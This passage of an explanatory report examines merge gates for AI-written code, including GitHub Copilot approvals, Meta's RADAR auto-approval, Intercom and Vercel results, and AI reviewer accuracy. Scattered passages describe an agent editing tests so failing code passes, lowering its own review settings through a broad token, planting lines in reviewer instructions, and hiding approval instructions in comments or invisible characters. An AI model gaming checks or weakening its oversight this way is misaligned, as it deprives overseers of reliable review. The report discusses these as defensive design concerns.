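Someone therefore has to read the refund function, and that person should understand refunds. The shop can arrange this with code owners, who are people or teams whose approval the gate requires for changes to particular files. A short file in the project lists them by path. The payments team owns the payments folder, and the support team owns the help pages. The agent's pull request changes both, so it needs an approval from each team. Without code owners, a colleague who knows only the help pages could approve the whole change. An engineer from the payments team is more likely to check what happens when a customer presses "cancel" twice.

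The gate also sets a minimum number of approvals, and a team should know whether owners' approvals count towards it. *Code Owners Review Settings*, from GitCode, another code-hosting service, describes both options. If the shop requires two approvals and owners count, approvals from the payments owner and the support owner are enough. If owners don't count, two more people have to approve the change. That is probably excessive for a small refund, but it might be sensible for the component that calculates every price in the shop.

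The engineer who gave Copilot the task can approve the resulting pull request, but according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, that approval "won't count toward the required number", and another reviewer must approve it. In the earlier preview documentation, the engineer could not approve the pull request at all.

The rule preserves the separation of duties. Without it, one person could both direct and approve a change, such as one that sends refunds to their own card. The rule matters at least as much for honest mistakes. An engineer who wrongly believes that customers have a day to cancel will write that into the task and then approve code that matches the task. A second person might notice that the policy allows only an hour.

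GitHub can enforce this because it has a record of who gave Copilot the task. If the shop runs a different agent under a separate account, the hosting software may have nothing linking that account to the engineer, and the engineer's approval could count. The shop would then need its own record of who started each task and a check that compares that name with the approver's.

### When Copilot supplies the approval

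Copilot also works as an AI reviewer. Its comments previously did not count towards required approvals, according to Microsoft's *Using Copilot as a reviewer in GitHub.com*. GitHub changed this on 1 September 2026. Every Copilot review now assesses whether the pull request is ready to approve, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*. The assessment does not affect the gate by itself, but if administrators turn on the new feature, Copilot can submit an approval that counts in the same way as a colleague's.

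GitHub left the feature off by default. A company that uses GitHub across several organisations can keep it off everywhere or let each organisation decide. An organisation can turn it on for all, some or none of its repositories (a repository holds the code and history of one project), or let each repository's administrators decide. Those administrators can also restrict Copilot's approvals to certain file paths. GitHub's documentation from that month still labelled the feature a public preview that may change. Neither the notice of 17 November nor GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) of 6 November, which covers other updates to the reviewer, announces an end to the preview.

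The shop could use file paths to accept Copilot's approval for help pages but require a person's approval for payments. Smith (2026), in *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests*, suggests a similar division, in which Copilot might approve documentation and test fixtures while people approve anything that touches logins or payments. Documentation is a reasonable place to start, though an error on the help page can still mislead customers about money. Test fixtures, the sample data that tests use, are riskier because changing them can make a faulty refund function pass its tests.

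Payment code is a poor candidate for skipping human review, partly because AI reviewers miss many issues. By GitHub's own estimates, they catch 57% to 67%, depending on how thorough a review the customer pays for (Help Net Security, *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change*, 2026). Whether any code can safely skip human review also depends on how a team scores that code's risk.

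The new feature could also undo the rule about the person who assigned the task. In August 2026, GitHub extended full Copilot reviews to pull requests opened by Copilot's own coding agent. Together, the published rules seem to allow a repository that requires one approval to merge a change that one engineer requested and Copilot both wrote and approved. The engineer's approval would not count, but Copilot's would be enough. The shop can prevent this by requiring two approvals, because Copilot could supply only one and the other would have to come from someone who did not assign the task.

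### New commits, the merge queue and the release

Suppose the payments engineer spots the double refund and asks for a correction. The agent adds a commit, a saved set of edits, to the pull request. If the support team had already approved the earlier version, the gate cancels that approval, because nobody on the team has seen the new code. Teams call this stale-approval dismissal. Without it, an author could win approval for a harmless change and then add a harmful one. An agent could easily do this by accident, since agents often keep editing a pull request in response to comments and failed tests.

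The rule takes some of reviewers' time, because even a corrected comma sends the pull request back to them. It also applies to Copilot's approvals. Copilot reviews new commits automatically only if the team has set it to, so someone may have to request another review. Dismissal does not help if the payments engineer corrects the function and then approves it, because nobody else has checked the correction. The shop can prevent this by requiring an approval from someone other than the author of the latest commit.

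Once the approvals are complete, the pull request joins the merge queue. The earlier tests ran the agent's change against main, the shared code, but main may have changed since. Suppose a colleague has converted the payment system from pounds to pence. Both changes passed their tests separately, but together they would refund nine pence instead of £9. The queue puts approved changes in order, combines each with main and the changes ahead of it, and runs the tests on the combination. If the tests fail, the queue removes the change and main stays as it was. Agents make the queue more useful because they produce more changes at once.

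After the merge, the shop releases the new version to 1% of its customers and watches the number and size of refunds. This catches errors that appear only with real customers and connections between live systems. A New Relic study, cited in Help Net Security's report on GitHub's scanning, found that AI-generated code introduced nearly twice as many critical problems in running systems as code written by engineers and reviewed by their peers. The comparison does not separate the effect of the author from the effect of the review, and New Relic sells monitoring software, so it profits when companies worry about such problems. But a staged release is worthwhile even if AI-written code is no worse.

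### How a configured gate can still fail

A bad change can get through even with all of these rules switched on. The simplest way around them is administrator bypass. Companies often let a few people merge without meeting the rules, because an urgent repair may not be able to wait for a reviewer. If the engineer is one of them, they can merge the refund change with no approval. An agent that runs with an administrator's credentials may inherit the same exemption. Exemptions can also apply to a single check. On 6 November, GitHub announced a bypass list for the rule that requests Copilot reviews automatically, and accounts on the list no longer receive those reviews. If a team lists its agent's account to save money, it loses the automatic AI review on the changes it probably most wanted reviewed.

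Broad credentials are dangerous even without an exemption. Programs identify themselves to GitHub with tokens that carry specific permissions. According to the same notice, a token with permission to write administration settings can change how thoroughly Copilot reviews a repository and whether it follows the team's own review instructions. If the shop once gave its agent such a token to set up new projects, the agent could now lower the standard of review for its own pull request. It might do so without bad intent, treating a strict setting as an obstacle to getting its change merged, much as OpenAI's model treated its sandbox.

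Agents that repair failed checks create a related problem, because they can make a failing test pass by changing the test instead of correcting the code. One such feature, Agent Merge in GitHub's Copilot app, follows a pull request through review, deals with failing checks, and can complete the merge if the developer allows it. If the refund function pays customers who cancel after 61 minutes, an agent could edit the test to expect the payment, and every check would pass. To prevent this, the shop can make the payments team the code owner of the payment tests, so that any edit to them needs human approval, or it can run a copy of the tests that the agent cannot alter.

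The agent may also be able to edit the gate itself, because the workflow definitions, the list of code owners and the instructions for AI reviewers are often ordinary files in the same repository as the product. On GitHub, Copilot reads its review instructions from the branch under review, not from main, so that developers can try out new instructions before merging them. A pull request can therefore change the instructions for its own review. If the agent added a line saying that another team had already checked the refund code, Copilot would read that line while reviewing the refund code and might be influenced by it. To guard against this, the shop can assign all these files to a human code owner and exclude them from the paths that Copilot may approve.

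Finally, the rules may not cover the code that matters. According to GitHub's instructions for automatic reviews, an administrator has to activate a set of rules and choose which branches and repositories it covers. The administrator can choose them by name pattern, and exclusions apply after inclusions. Suppose the shop includes every repository whose name begins with "shop" and excludes those ending in "test". If a payment project began as an experiment named "shop-refunds-test" and kept that name when it went live, it has no gate, and nobody will see an error message. To find such gaps, the shop can use the agent's account to submit harmless changes to every repository that handles money, each breaking one rule, and confirm that none of them can merge.

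## Which code changes can be merged without a human reviewer?

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the most detailed accounts of how to decide which pull requests software can approve. It describes RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), a system that approves and merges changes that no colleague has reviewed. The authors work at Meta and have released no data on individual changes, so outsiders cannot check their results.

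Meta built RADAR because its reviewers were falling behind. Within a year, the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, and the RADAR paper attributes more than 80% of that rise to AI agents. The amount of code per change merged by people also more than doubled. In some large groups, thousands of changes were waiting for a reviewer.

### Sorting changes by their source

RADAR first sorts changes by who or what wrote them, because each source has its own rules. The most lenient rules are for codemods, programs that make the same kind of edit throughout a company's code. For example, if the online shop renamed its delivery-fee function, a codemod could replace the old name in 3,000 places. Some codemods follow fixed rules without AI. Meta's engineers vet such a codemod once, and RADAR can then approve its changes without having AI review each one.

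Other codemods use a language model to write each edit, so a good edit in one file is weak evidence that the next will be good. RADAR checks each of these changes separately.

It also checks each change from RACER, Meta's AI agent for routine jobs such as deleting unused code. RACER follows runbooks, each a set of stored instructions for one kind of job. At the time of the study, RACER was getting about 3,000 changes merged a week, 59% of them without human revisions.

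A runbook must qualify for automatic approval through its record over the previous 60 days. Its changes must have caused no production incidents (failures in the live product), and engineers must have reverted or rejected few of them. Enough changes must also have been merged to give the record some statistical weight. Two runbooks that make identical edits can therefore be treated differently if one has a history of reverts.

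The minimum number of changes matters because a short record is almost always clean. If one change in 1,000 causes an incident, a runbook that has landed 50 changes has a 95% chance of having caused none. The record also depends on the AI model that wrote the changes, so a company that copies this rule should restart the 60 days whenever it switches models.

Meta also caps how many changes each runbook can land in a day, with limits from 10 to 2,000. A mistake in a runbook can recur in every change made with it. If a runbook starts producing bad changes on Monday morning and someone notices on Wednesday evening, a cap of 10 allows up to 30 bad changes, while a cap of 2,000 allows up to 6,000.

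Some changes need a human reviewer no matter how good their source's record is. RADAR doesn't approve changes to open-source code, changes that need an additional review under another Meta rule, or changes to code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on companies' financial reporting. Meta permanently blocks runbooks that have caused incidents or that target sensitive areas. It also excludes runbooks with words such as "test" in their names, so that AI does not alter the test infrastructure without human oversight. However, a runbook without such a word in its name, such as "speed up checkout checks", could also edit tests.

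### Scoring the risk

Most of the remaining changes then need a low enough Diff Risk Score, which is a machine-learning model's estimate of how likely a change is to cause harm, mainly a production incident. Meta first used the score to decide which changes could land during a code freeze, and it now supports about 20 tools. Adams and colleagues say that using the score to flag 10% of changes can catch 60% of those that cause incidents, compared with 10% if changes were flagged at random. The other 40% of incident-causing changes would still go unflagged.

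RADAR uses the score as a percentile cutoff. P5 means that only the safest 5% of changes qualify, and higher numbers are looser. Runbooks with strong records get P50, other runbooks and AI sources get P20, and changes written by people get P5 by default.

People face the strictest limit, probably in part because a runbook repeats one narrow job, while an engineer's next change could be almost anything.

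A percentile measures only how risky a change is relative to other changes. If Meta recalculates the ranking from recent changes, and agents start to write riskier code everywhere, the safest half will still qualify even though it has become riskier.

Each organisation within Meta can also set its own limits. OrgA, as the paper calls one of these organisations, set such a loose limit for AI and other automated sources that the score barely filters their changes. OrgA relies on the AI reviewer instead. A RADAR approval therefore involves less checking in some parts of Meta than in others.

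### AI review and the waiting period

The earlier filters use facts such as which files a change touches. The AI reviewer, a language model, reads the code and works out what the change does. It can approve a change only if it places every edit in a safe category, such as dead code removal, formatting, comments, extra logging or new tests, and gives a confidence score of at least 8 out of 10. If it finds even one warning sign, such as a bug, a security flaw, slow performance or a major restructuring, the change goes to a person.

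If the shop used these rules, an agent wouldn't have to wait for a colleague before adding a line that logs each refund, but a new way of calculating refunds should go to the payments team. However, Meta's AI reviewer may also approve changes to how the product behaves if it rates them as correct and low-risk.

The score of 8 is a number that a language model generates, not an 80% chance that the change is safe. Adams and colleagues do not report how often the reviewer is wrong when it gives an 8, or how many more faults a limit of 9 would have stopped.

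After approval, a change from an automated source waits for a set time before it is merged, and a person can still reject it during that time. The change is merged if nobody objects, so the delay helps only if somebody looks. The paper doesn't report the usual length of the delay or how often anyone has used it.

When a person writes a change, RADAR can relax human review in two steps. The first step lets the author merge the change immediately and has a colleague review it afterwards. To qualify, the author must have a suitable job and belong to a team with an on-call rota, so that someone can respond if the change breaks something. Interns must also have worked at Meta for at least 60 days. The change must have acceptable test results, avoid a list of sensitive files and phrases, have an acceptable risk score, and pass the AI review. If the change also meets stricter criteria, RADAR drops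 the later review. The author can ask for a human reviewer at any point.

### What Meta reports

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, or about 62%. On its busiest days, it reviewed more than 25,000. Adams and colleagues report that engineers reverted RADAR-reviewed changes at one third the rate of other changes, and that production incidents occurred at one fiftieth the rate.

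Both ratios may make RADAR look safer than it is, because the paper calculates the rates over all the changes RADAR reviewed, including those it did not land. A change that never lands cannot cause an incident, so counting it lowers the rate. In the worst case, the 203,570 changes that RADAR did not land never landed at all, and the comparison group contains only landed changes. RADAR's revert rate would then be just over half that of other changes, and its incident rate would still be only about one thirty-first.

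According to a footnote, experts examined all the production incidents, and "none were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". The wording is unclear, but it probably means that a reviewer would not have caught any of them. Hindsight tends to make faults look easier to catch, so this judgement deserves some weight. But the paper gives neither the number of incidents nor the experts' method.

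During the rollout, Meta loosened a risk limit from P25 to P50. The paper concludes that this increased the share of changes RADAR could approve without making the product less safe. RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes after the limit was loosened, but the paper does not give the earlier share. It also reports revert and incident ratios only for the whole rollout, not separately for the periods before and after the change, so the published figures don't establish whether the looser limit was harmless.

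The paper reports that RADAR reduced the median time from publishing a change to closing it by "over 330%", which is impossible because a 100% reduction would already bring the time to zero. The figure may mean that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, or 4.3 times as long, in which case RADAR cut the time by about 77%. Without the two medians, this is a guess. The paper also reports a 35% fall in the median time that changes spend waiting for and undergoing review, which is possible.

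### Why low-risk changes look safe whoever approves them

RADAR handles changes that Meta has already selected as unlikely to cause trouble. They would probably have a low incident rate whoever approved them. Because of this selection effect, comparing them with all other changes does not show whether AI review is safer than human review.

Suppose, using invented totals, that a company makes 10,000 changes, 20 of which would cause incidents if nobody reviewed them. A risk score with the accuracy Meta describes would flag 1,000 changes, including 12 of those 20. The other 8 would be among the 9,000 changes it did not flag.

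| Group | Changes | Incidents | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as risky | 1,000 | 12 | 1.2% |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | 8 | 0.089% |
| All changes | 10,000 | 20 | 0.2% |

The flagged changes have 13.5 times the incident rate of the others before any person or AI has reviewed either group, so the gap comes from the sorting alone.

Meta's gap is larger, but RADAR also selects changes more narrowly. If a risk score left only 2% of all incidents in the safest half of changes, that half would have about one fiftieth the incident rate of the other half. RADAR also uses exclusions, track records and an AI reviewer that rejects anything suspicious. People outside Meta can't tell how much of the fiftyfold gap comes from selecting safer changes.

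The comparison can even hide harm. Suppose the 9,000 unflagged changes are merged without human review and cause 16 incidents, when careful reviewers would have kept the number to 8. Skipping review has doubled the incident rate for these changes to 0.18%, but that is still less than a sixth of the rate for the flagged changes. A manager who compared only the two groups would conclude that automatic approval was working very well.

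Adams and colleagues' data suggest that Meta can find a large group of changes that rarely cause incidents, and that this group has stayed safe enough without human reviewers for Meta to keep expanding RADAR. Their data do not support their broader conclusion that systems like RADAR can reduce review delays "without compromising production safety". They acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random and that their safety result is "not a causal estimate".

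A fair test would take only changes that qualify for automatic approval and randomly send some to human reviewers, so that the two groups differ only in who approved them. Because incidents are rare, the test would need about 26,000 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the incident rate from 0.089% to 0.18%. At its busiest, RADAR could approve that many in a few days.

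### Intercom compares authors, not approvers

Intercom, which makes customer service software, reported in *AI is approving our pull requests* (April 2026) that AI agents drive over 93% of the pull requests in its two main codebases. But the company's own AI system approves over 19% of all pull requests with no human reviewer.

The system divides each review among several AI agents. One checks whether the change matches its description, another looks for logic errors, and another looks for safety problems. When Intercom tried the system on old pull requests, it flagged a one-line wording change that looked harmless. The engineers first thought the flag was a mistake, then found that the new text contradicted a rule elsewhere in the code for checking user input. A team that classed all text changes as low-risk would have merged it.

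The system does not approve large pull requests and requires the author to break them up. This rule is sensible because small changes are easier to test and undo. However, an agent can split a large change into twenty small ones in seconds. If the system judges each one alone, all twenty may pass without anyone considering the overall design. OpenAI found a similar weakness in controls that judged its model's actions one at a time. A reviewer could avoid this problem by approving the plan for the whole set before the agent submits the first change.

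Intercom reports that engineers reverted 0.53% of AI-authored changes to its backend, the code that runs on its servers, compared with 5.39% of human-authored ones. For the frontend, the part that users see, the rates were 0.22% and 2.00%. The company treats these figures as evidence for its automated approvals, but they compare AI authors with human authors, and a person may well have approved the AI-authored code. If agents drive 93% of pull requests and the AI system approves 19%, then at least 74% of all pull requests were agent-driven but not automatically approved. Human review may therefore explain much of the low revert rate.

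The comparison is also weak evidence that AI writes better code. Intercom does not compare tasks of similar difficulty, and when agents do more than nine tenths of the work, the rest may be unusually difficult, such as urgent repairs or changes to old systems that the agents handle badly. Engineers may also respond to an agent's mistake by asking for a quick correction, which would not count as a revert.

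In a pilot that tested the approvals more directly, engineers reverted none of the more than 100 pull requests that the AI system had approved. This is encouraging, but the sample is too small to rule out a fairly high revert rate. If 2% of such changes needed reverting, a set of 100 would still have no reverts about 13% of the time.

The same applies to a report from Customer.io, which sells marketing software. In *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, Bates counts 500 AI-approved pull requests without a production incident, while merge time fell from 3.5 hours to 33 minutes. At the table's invented incident rate of 0.2%, 500 ordinary changes would have more than a one-in-three chance of causing no incidents, and the chance would be even higher for low-risk changes.

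### A closer comparison at Vercel

Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, describes a classifier built on Google's Gemini model in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*. The classifier labels each pull request as high or low risk based on its title, description and code. High-risk changes, such as those to logins, payments or security, need human approval. An AI agent approves low-risk changes, but engineers can still ask a colleague to review them.

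Of the changes labeled low-risk, 671 skipped human review, and engineers reverted none of them. Another 513 went to a reviewer anyway, and engineers reverted two (0.39%). Comparing these two groups gives much better evidence than a comparison with all other changes, because both groups had the same label.

Even so, engineers chose which changes to show to a colleague, and they may have chosen the ones they felt unsure about. The numbers are also small. If review made no difference, both reverts would fall in the reviewed group by chance almost one time in five. Vercel calculates that the true revert rate for the skipped changes could be as high as 0.6%. There is no sign that skipping review caused harm, but the sample is too small to detect a modest increase in reverts. Counting reverts also misses faults that nobody noticed or that engineers fixed another way.

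The classifier makes mistakes in both directions. It flags 93% of changes that affect data integrity and 92% of changes that affect security, so it labels about one in thirteen of these changes as low-risk. Vercel therefore requires a person to approve any change to 100 or more files, and any change to files that have code owners, whatever label the classifier gives it.

Vercel introduced the system in stages. The classifier first labelled changes without affecting them, and engineers spent about three weeks improving its instructions. It then explained its labels in public comments so that colleagues could challenge them. Its labels led to approvals only after these two stages.

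Vercel also decided in advance when to stop. One trigger was a revert rate above 5.1%, three times the usual rate for the whole codebase. That limit would be far too loose for low-risk changes alone, because it is thirteen times the rate Vercel found among low-risk changes that were reviewed. Vercel also used a 1% threshold for the changes that skipped review, which suits them better. A company that copies the method should compare low-risk changes with the past revert rate for low-risk changes, or the selection effect will hide a problem here too.

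### Whose changes may qualify

PyTorch, an open-source library that began at Meta and is used to build AI models, has adopted a version of RADAR. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that an AI reviewer can now approve pull requests from the project's maintainers. In its May plan for such a tool, PyTorch (2026) limited automatic approval to pull requests from maintainers who could already approve changes to the files in question. A change from an unknown agent like the one that submitted code to Matplotlib would not qualify, however harmless it looked.

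The plan presents this limit as a matter of trust in the author, and it expects anyone who submits AI-written code in place of their own to read every line and take responsibility for it. As of May, the main PyTorch repository did not accept AI-generated code that nobody had reviewed. Under those rules, automatic approval replaces the second reader of a change. At Meta, a change from a RACER runbook can land without any human reading it, so PyTorch's version is more cautious in this respect.

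The plan goes further than RADAR in another respect. It would apply the method to PyTorch, which is open source, whereas RADAR leaves changes to open-source code to human reviewers. The plan gives no figures to show that the method is safe there. It says only that RADAR's approvals inside Meta "are good" and that the tool should not lower PyTorch's standard for merging.

Trust in the author matters partly because people can try to trick an AI reviewer. An attacker might hide an instruction to approve the change in a code comment or write it in invisible characters. Vercel removes these characters and never gives automatic approval to first-time contributors. Its classifier can't run commands and can only choose between the two labels. Vercel acknowledges that no single defence is complete and expects a successful attack to get one low-risk change approved. That is too optimistic, because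 an attacker who can fool the classifier would get a dangerous change labelled low-risk. Protection would then depend on the rules about file owners and the number of files.

Even honest authors have an incentive to understate risk, because a low-risk label saves them the wait for review. Stark, of the software company Ona, describes a policy under which engineers may not classify their own changes as low-risk, and software instead applies fixed criteria to every pull request. To find the criteria, the company spent two weeks tracking pull requests that human reviewers approved without comment. These were small, passed their tests, and touched neither sensitive areas nor infrastructure. But approval without comment does not prove that a change was safe, since the reviewer may have missed something.

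Other companies have used similar limits. Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now* describes an AI system that is the only reviewer for a restricted set of low-risk changes, and credits Intercom as one of its inspirations. Teams can now buy this kind of system too. In November 2026, Anthropic released a trial version of Claude Approvals, which follows a policy that the team writes in plain language and stores in its repository. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) notes that, with the right GitHub settings, a change can merge without human involvement. Anthropic advises most customers to start in observe-only mode, as Vercel did. Like the other files that define a gate, the policy file needs a human code owner.

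Anthropic also released figures from the team that develops its coding agent. *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the team more than doubled its merged pull requests between June and September, while the share that engineers reverted fell by over 40%. Automated review was only part of the team's process, so the figures don't isolate its effect. The number of reverted changes could still have risen. If merges exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, the team would have reverted 20% more changes than before.

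### Risk-based selection or a senior engineer for everything

The main alternative is to require a senior engineer to approve every AI-assisted change. Press reports attributed such a rule to Amazon, which denies having one. The rule is simple to state and check, doesn't depend on a model to predict which changes are dangerous, and makes a named person answerable for each decision. It also keeps experienced engineers familiar with the code. Adams and colleagues recognise the loss of this familiarity as a drawback of automation. They consider automation worthwhile at present but warn that this may change as RADAR takes over more reviews.

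The rule's weakness is that it selects changes by how they were written. A senior engineer would have to review an AI-corrected spelling mistake on a help page, but any colleague could review a new pricing formula that an engineer had typed by hand. When agents drive 93% of a company's pull requests, as at Intercom, the rule covers nearly every change. If senior engineers spent ten minutes on each of the 25,000 changes that RADAR reviews on a busy day, Meta would need more than 500 of them to do nothing else for eight hours.

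When reviewers' time is limited, the choice between reviewing every change and reviewing only flagged ones depends on how well people review in a hurry. In the invented example, suppose the company has 500 hours to review 10,000 changes. Reviewers can spend three minutes on every change, or 30 minutes on each of the 1,000 flagged changes. If the long reviews catch 9 of the 12 harmful changes in the flagged group, 11 incidents remain: three that reviewers missed and eight that the score did not flag. Reviewing every change does better only if three-minute reviews catch at least 10 of the 20 harmful changes. That seems unlikely if the faults are subtle, but it could happen if most of the harmful changes contained obvious mistakes.

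Vercel's experience offers some support for concentrating reviewers' attention on high-risk changes. After the company stopped requiring review for low-risk changes, the average reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to about five. The wait before someone began reviewing a large high-risk change fell from 24.7 hours to 9. Reviewers raised security concerns on 27.2% of high-risk changes, up from 6.3%. These are before-and-after figures, so something else may have contributed, such as a different mix of changes. Human review also did not prevent the only incident that forced Vercel to roll back a release during the experiment, which came from a change that the classifier had flagged as high-risk and a person had approved.

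Risk-based selection is therefore the better choice for a large company, as long as the company accepts that some harmful changes will look safe. It needs staged releases and quick rollback to limit the damage from those changes, and human review for every change in areas such as payments, where a single error could be very costly.

A small team that merges 40 changes a week can review all of them in ten hours if each takes 15 minutes. At an incident rate of 0.2%, it would see only about four incidents a year, which is too little data for its own risk score. It can require human approval for nearly everything and exempt a few kinds of change defined by file and size, such as spelling corrections on pages that don't mention prices or refunds.

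## How good are AI systems at reviewing code?

When an AI reviewer only comments on a change, a person still has to catch the faults it misses. The main danger then is that so many comments are wrong that engineers stop reading them. If the reviewer can also approve the change, as Meta's RADAR can, the faults it misses go straight into the product. A reviewer may therefore be good enough to comment on changes but not to approve them. Most published figures come from the companies that built the reviewers, and they measure the quality of the comments more than the faults the reviewers miss.

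### What an AI reviewer reads

The simplest AI reviewer gets the changed lines and an instruction to find bugs. Cloudflare, which runs a network that speeds up and protects websites, tried this early on. Its *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes many vague suggestions, reports of nonexistent syntax errors, and advice to add error handling to functions that already had it.

The last of these mistakes can happen when a model sees only the changed lines, because the function may handle errors in lines that the change did not touch. The model can miss real faults for the same reason. In the online shop's new refund code, the changed lines call the payment system to send the money. A customer who presses "cancel" twice could get two refunds if the payment system doesn't check for an earlier one, and the payment system's code is in another file. A reviewer with access to the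 whole repository can open that file. If it can also run code, it can simulate a double press and count the refunds.

OpenAI's *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the repository and run code. Training a model specifically for review improved the results further. Engineers hired by OpenAI judged the models' comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects.

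Some of what a reviewer needs is not in the repository. Trębacz's 2025 talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, which has the same title as the article, notes that the model often lacks information about the developer's intentions and the full environment in which the code will run. A written plan can supply part of this information. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* gives the example of a page for an insurer's customers that requests claims data every time it redraws. The code works, so a reviewer that had not read the plan would have little reason to object. But the plan says the page must store the data, because the older system behind it accepts only 50 requests a second.

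### How a finding becomes a comment, a block or an approval

The team that develops Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses several AI agents for each review. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, explains that some agents look for bugs in parallel, others vote on each finding, and the system ranks the remaining findings by severity. Voting can remove false alarms but can't recover a bug that none of the agents reported.

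According to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*, a Japanese summary of the team's account, the system drops remarks that are only about style and labels the rest as important, minor or already present before the change. Any open finding blocks the merge until someone fixes the fault or closes the discussion with a reason, so an engineer can overrule the reviewer. A separate AI security review can also block the merge.

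Another AI system sorts the changes by risk and decides how many human approvals each one needs. Ordinary product changes need one and the riskiest need two. Low-risk changes, such as new wording in the documentation, usually need none, so a review that finds no problems has the same effect as approving them.

Each correction gives the reviewer new code to read, so reviews can run for many rounds. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one of the team's pull requests went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. In another case, the reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer's commentary on the same account, reports that the team now stops the reviewer after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change.

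### Precision and recall

Two measures describe a reviewer's accuracy. Precision is the share of its findings that are real faults, and recall is the share of real faults that it finds.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 pull requests each contain one serious bug. An AI reviewer flags 80 of the 1,000, and 60 of those flags are correct. Its precision is 75% (60 out of 80) and its recall is 60% (60 out of 100). The review is useful because it lowers the chance that an unflagged pull request contains a serious bug from 10% to 4.3%. But a company that merges all 920 unflagged pull requests unread will release the 40 serious bugs the reviewer missed.

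Precision matters most when the reviewer comments on or blocks a change, because an engineer has to spend time on every false alarm. When the reviewer approves a change, nobody else will look for the bugs it missed, so recall matters most. Improving precision usually makes recall worse, and vice versa. A model that reports everything it suspects finds more bugs and raises more false alarms than the same model told to report only serious bugs it is sure of.

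OpenAI chose to favour precision, and Trębacz and colleagues accepted "modestly reduced recall" because developers bypass tools that are slow or noisy. This is sensible for a reviewer that comments, but it makes a review without comments weaker evidence that the code is safe. A company that wants automatic approval could set the same model to favour recall and send every change with a finding to a person. A false alarm would then lead to one human review, which the change would have needed anyway without the AI.

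Recall is also harder to measure, because someone has to know about the bugs that the reviewer missed. GitHub's estimate that its reviewers catch 57% to 67% of issues is a recall figure, and it depends on which issues GitHub counted. According to paddo, the Claude Code team turns each past incident into a test for its reviewer and drops any change that doesn't raise the reviewer's score. Other companies could copy this method with little effort. It covers only faults that someone eventually noticed, but those include the ones that did the most visible damage.

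### When a finding is worth raising

Even a correct finding can waste time. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a finding as:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

P(correct) is the probability that the finding is right, and P(incorrect) is the probability that it is wrong. The cost saved is the harm the company avoids by fixing the fault. An engineer has to check the finding whether it is right or wrong, so the cost of checking always counts in full. A false alarm does further damage if, for example, it leads the engineer to change code that was working.

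The table applies the expression to two findings about the shop's refund code, using invented numbers. An engineer's time costs £60 an hour. Checking the double refund takes 15 minutes, and checking the remark about an unclear variable name takes one minute.

| | Double refund | Unclear name |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the finding is correct | 60% | 95% |
| Cost saved if correct | £2,000 | £1 |
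| Cost of checking | £15 | £1 |
| Cost of a false alarm | £20 | £2 |
| Expected value of raising it | £1,177 | −£0.15 |

The reviewer should report the double refund despite a 40% chance of being wrong, because with these costs a report is worth making if it has more than about a 2% chance of being right. The remark about the name is almost certainly right, but it costs slightly more to read than it saves. A rule that posts only findings above 80% confidence would post the remark about the name and drop the double refund. Teams can instead tell the reviewer which kinds of finding matter. Anthropic's example instructions reserve the label "important" for faults that would break the product's behaviour, leak data or breach a policy, and cap minor remarks at five per review.

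In practice the costs are guesses, and the cost of checking a finding varies widely. Trębacz recalls several times when she thought a comment on her own old code was wrong and discovered only after an hour's work that it was right. If checking the double refund took an hour, it would cost £60, and the finding would still be well worth raising. But an engineer who spends only five minutes checking it may dismiss it, and then the shop saves nothing.

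### What OpenAI's figures show

As of October 2025, OpenAI's code reviewer was checking more than 100,000 pull requests a day for outside users, and by December it was checking every pull request inside the company. The reviewer is part of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which also writes much of the code. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer commented on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex, and that 46% of those comments led to a code change, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written pull requests.

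These percentages measure how often authors acted on comments, not how often the comments were correct. An author may ignore a correct comment because the fault is minor, or follow a mistaken one to get the change through. Still, authors judged about half of the comments to be worth some work, which is a good result compared with other findings. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026) cites a large analysis in which developers acted on 60% of human comments but only 0.9% to 19.2% of comments from AI reviewers, depending on the tool. OpenAI's reviewer may be better than those tools, and OpenAI's engineers may also be more willing to act on comments from their own company's product.

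The 36% figure doesn't show how many bugs the reviewer missed in the other 64% of pull requests. To study recall, OpenAI measured how many known problems in its own code the current reviewer found with different amounts of computing. An earlier reviewer had raised these problems, and people had confirmed them. The current reviewer found a large share of the serious ones even with a small fraction of the computing that Codex had used to write the code. But it found fewer in code written by Codex than in code written by people, and its recall on Codex's code fell faster as its computing budget shrank.

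The real recall is probably lower than this test suggests, because the test leaves out any bug that the earlier reviewer missed. OpenAI says that the reviewer "remains similarly effective" on code from its own model, which is generous, since both the response to comments and the recall were worse for Codex's code. The weaker response to comments may not mean that the reviews were worse. For example, engineers may care less about code they did not write. The lower recall is harder to explain that way, although OpenAI suggests that the bugs in the two kinds of code may differ in difficulty.

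### When the same model writes and reviews the code

A more worrying explanation is that the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the writer. Suppose the shop's policy lets customers cancel "within an hour", and the model writes refund code that counts the hour from dispatch instead of from the order. When the same model reviews the code, it may misread the policy the same way and find nothing wrong.

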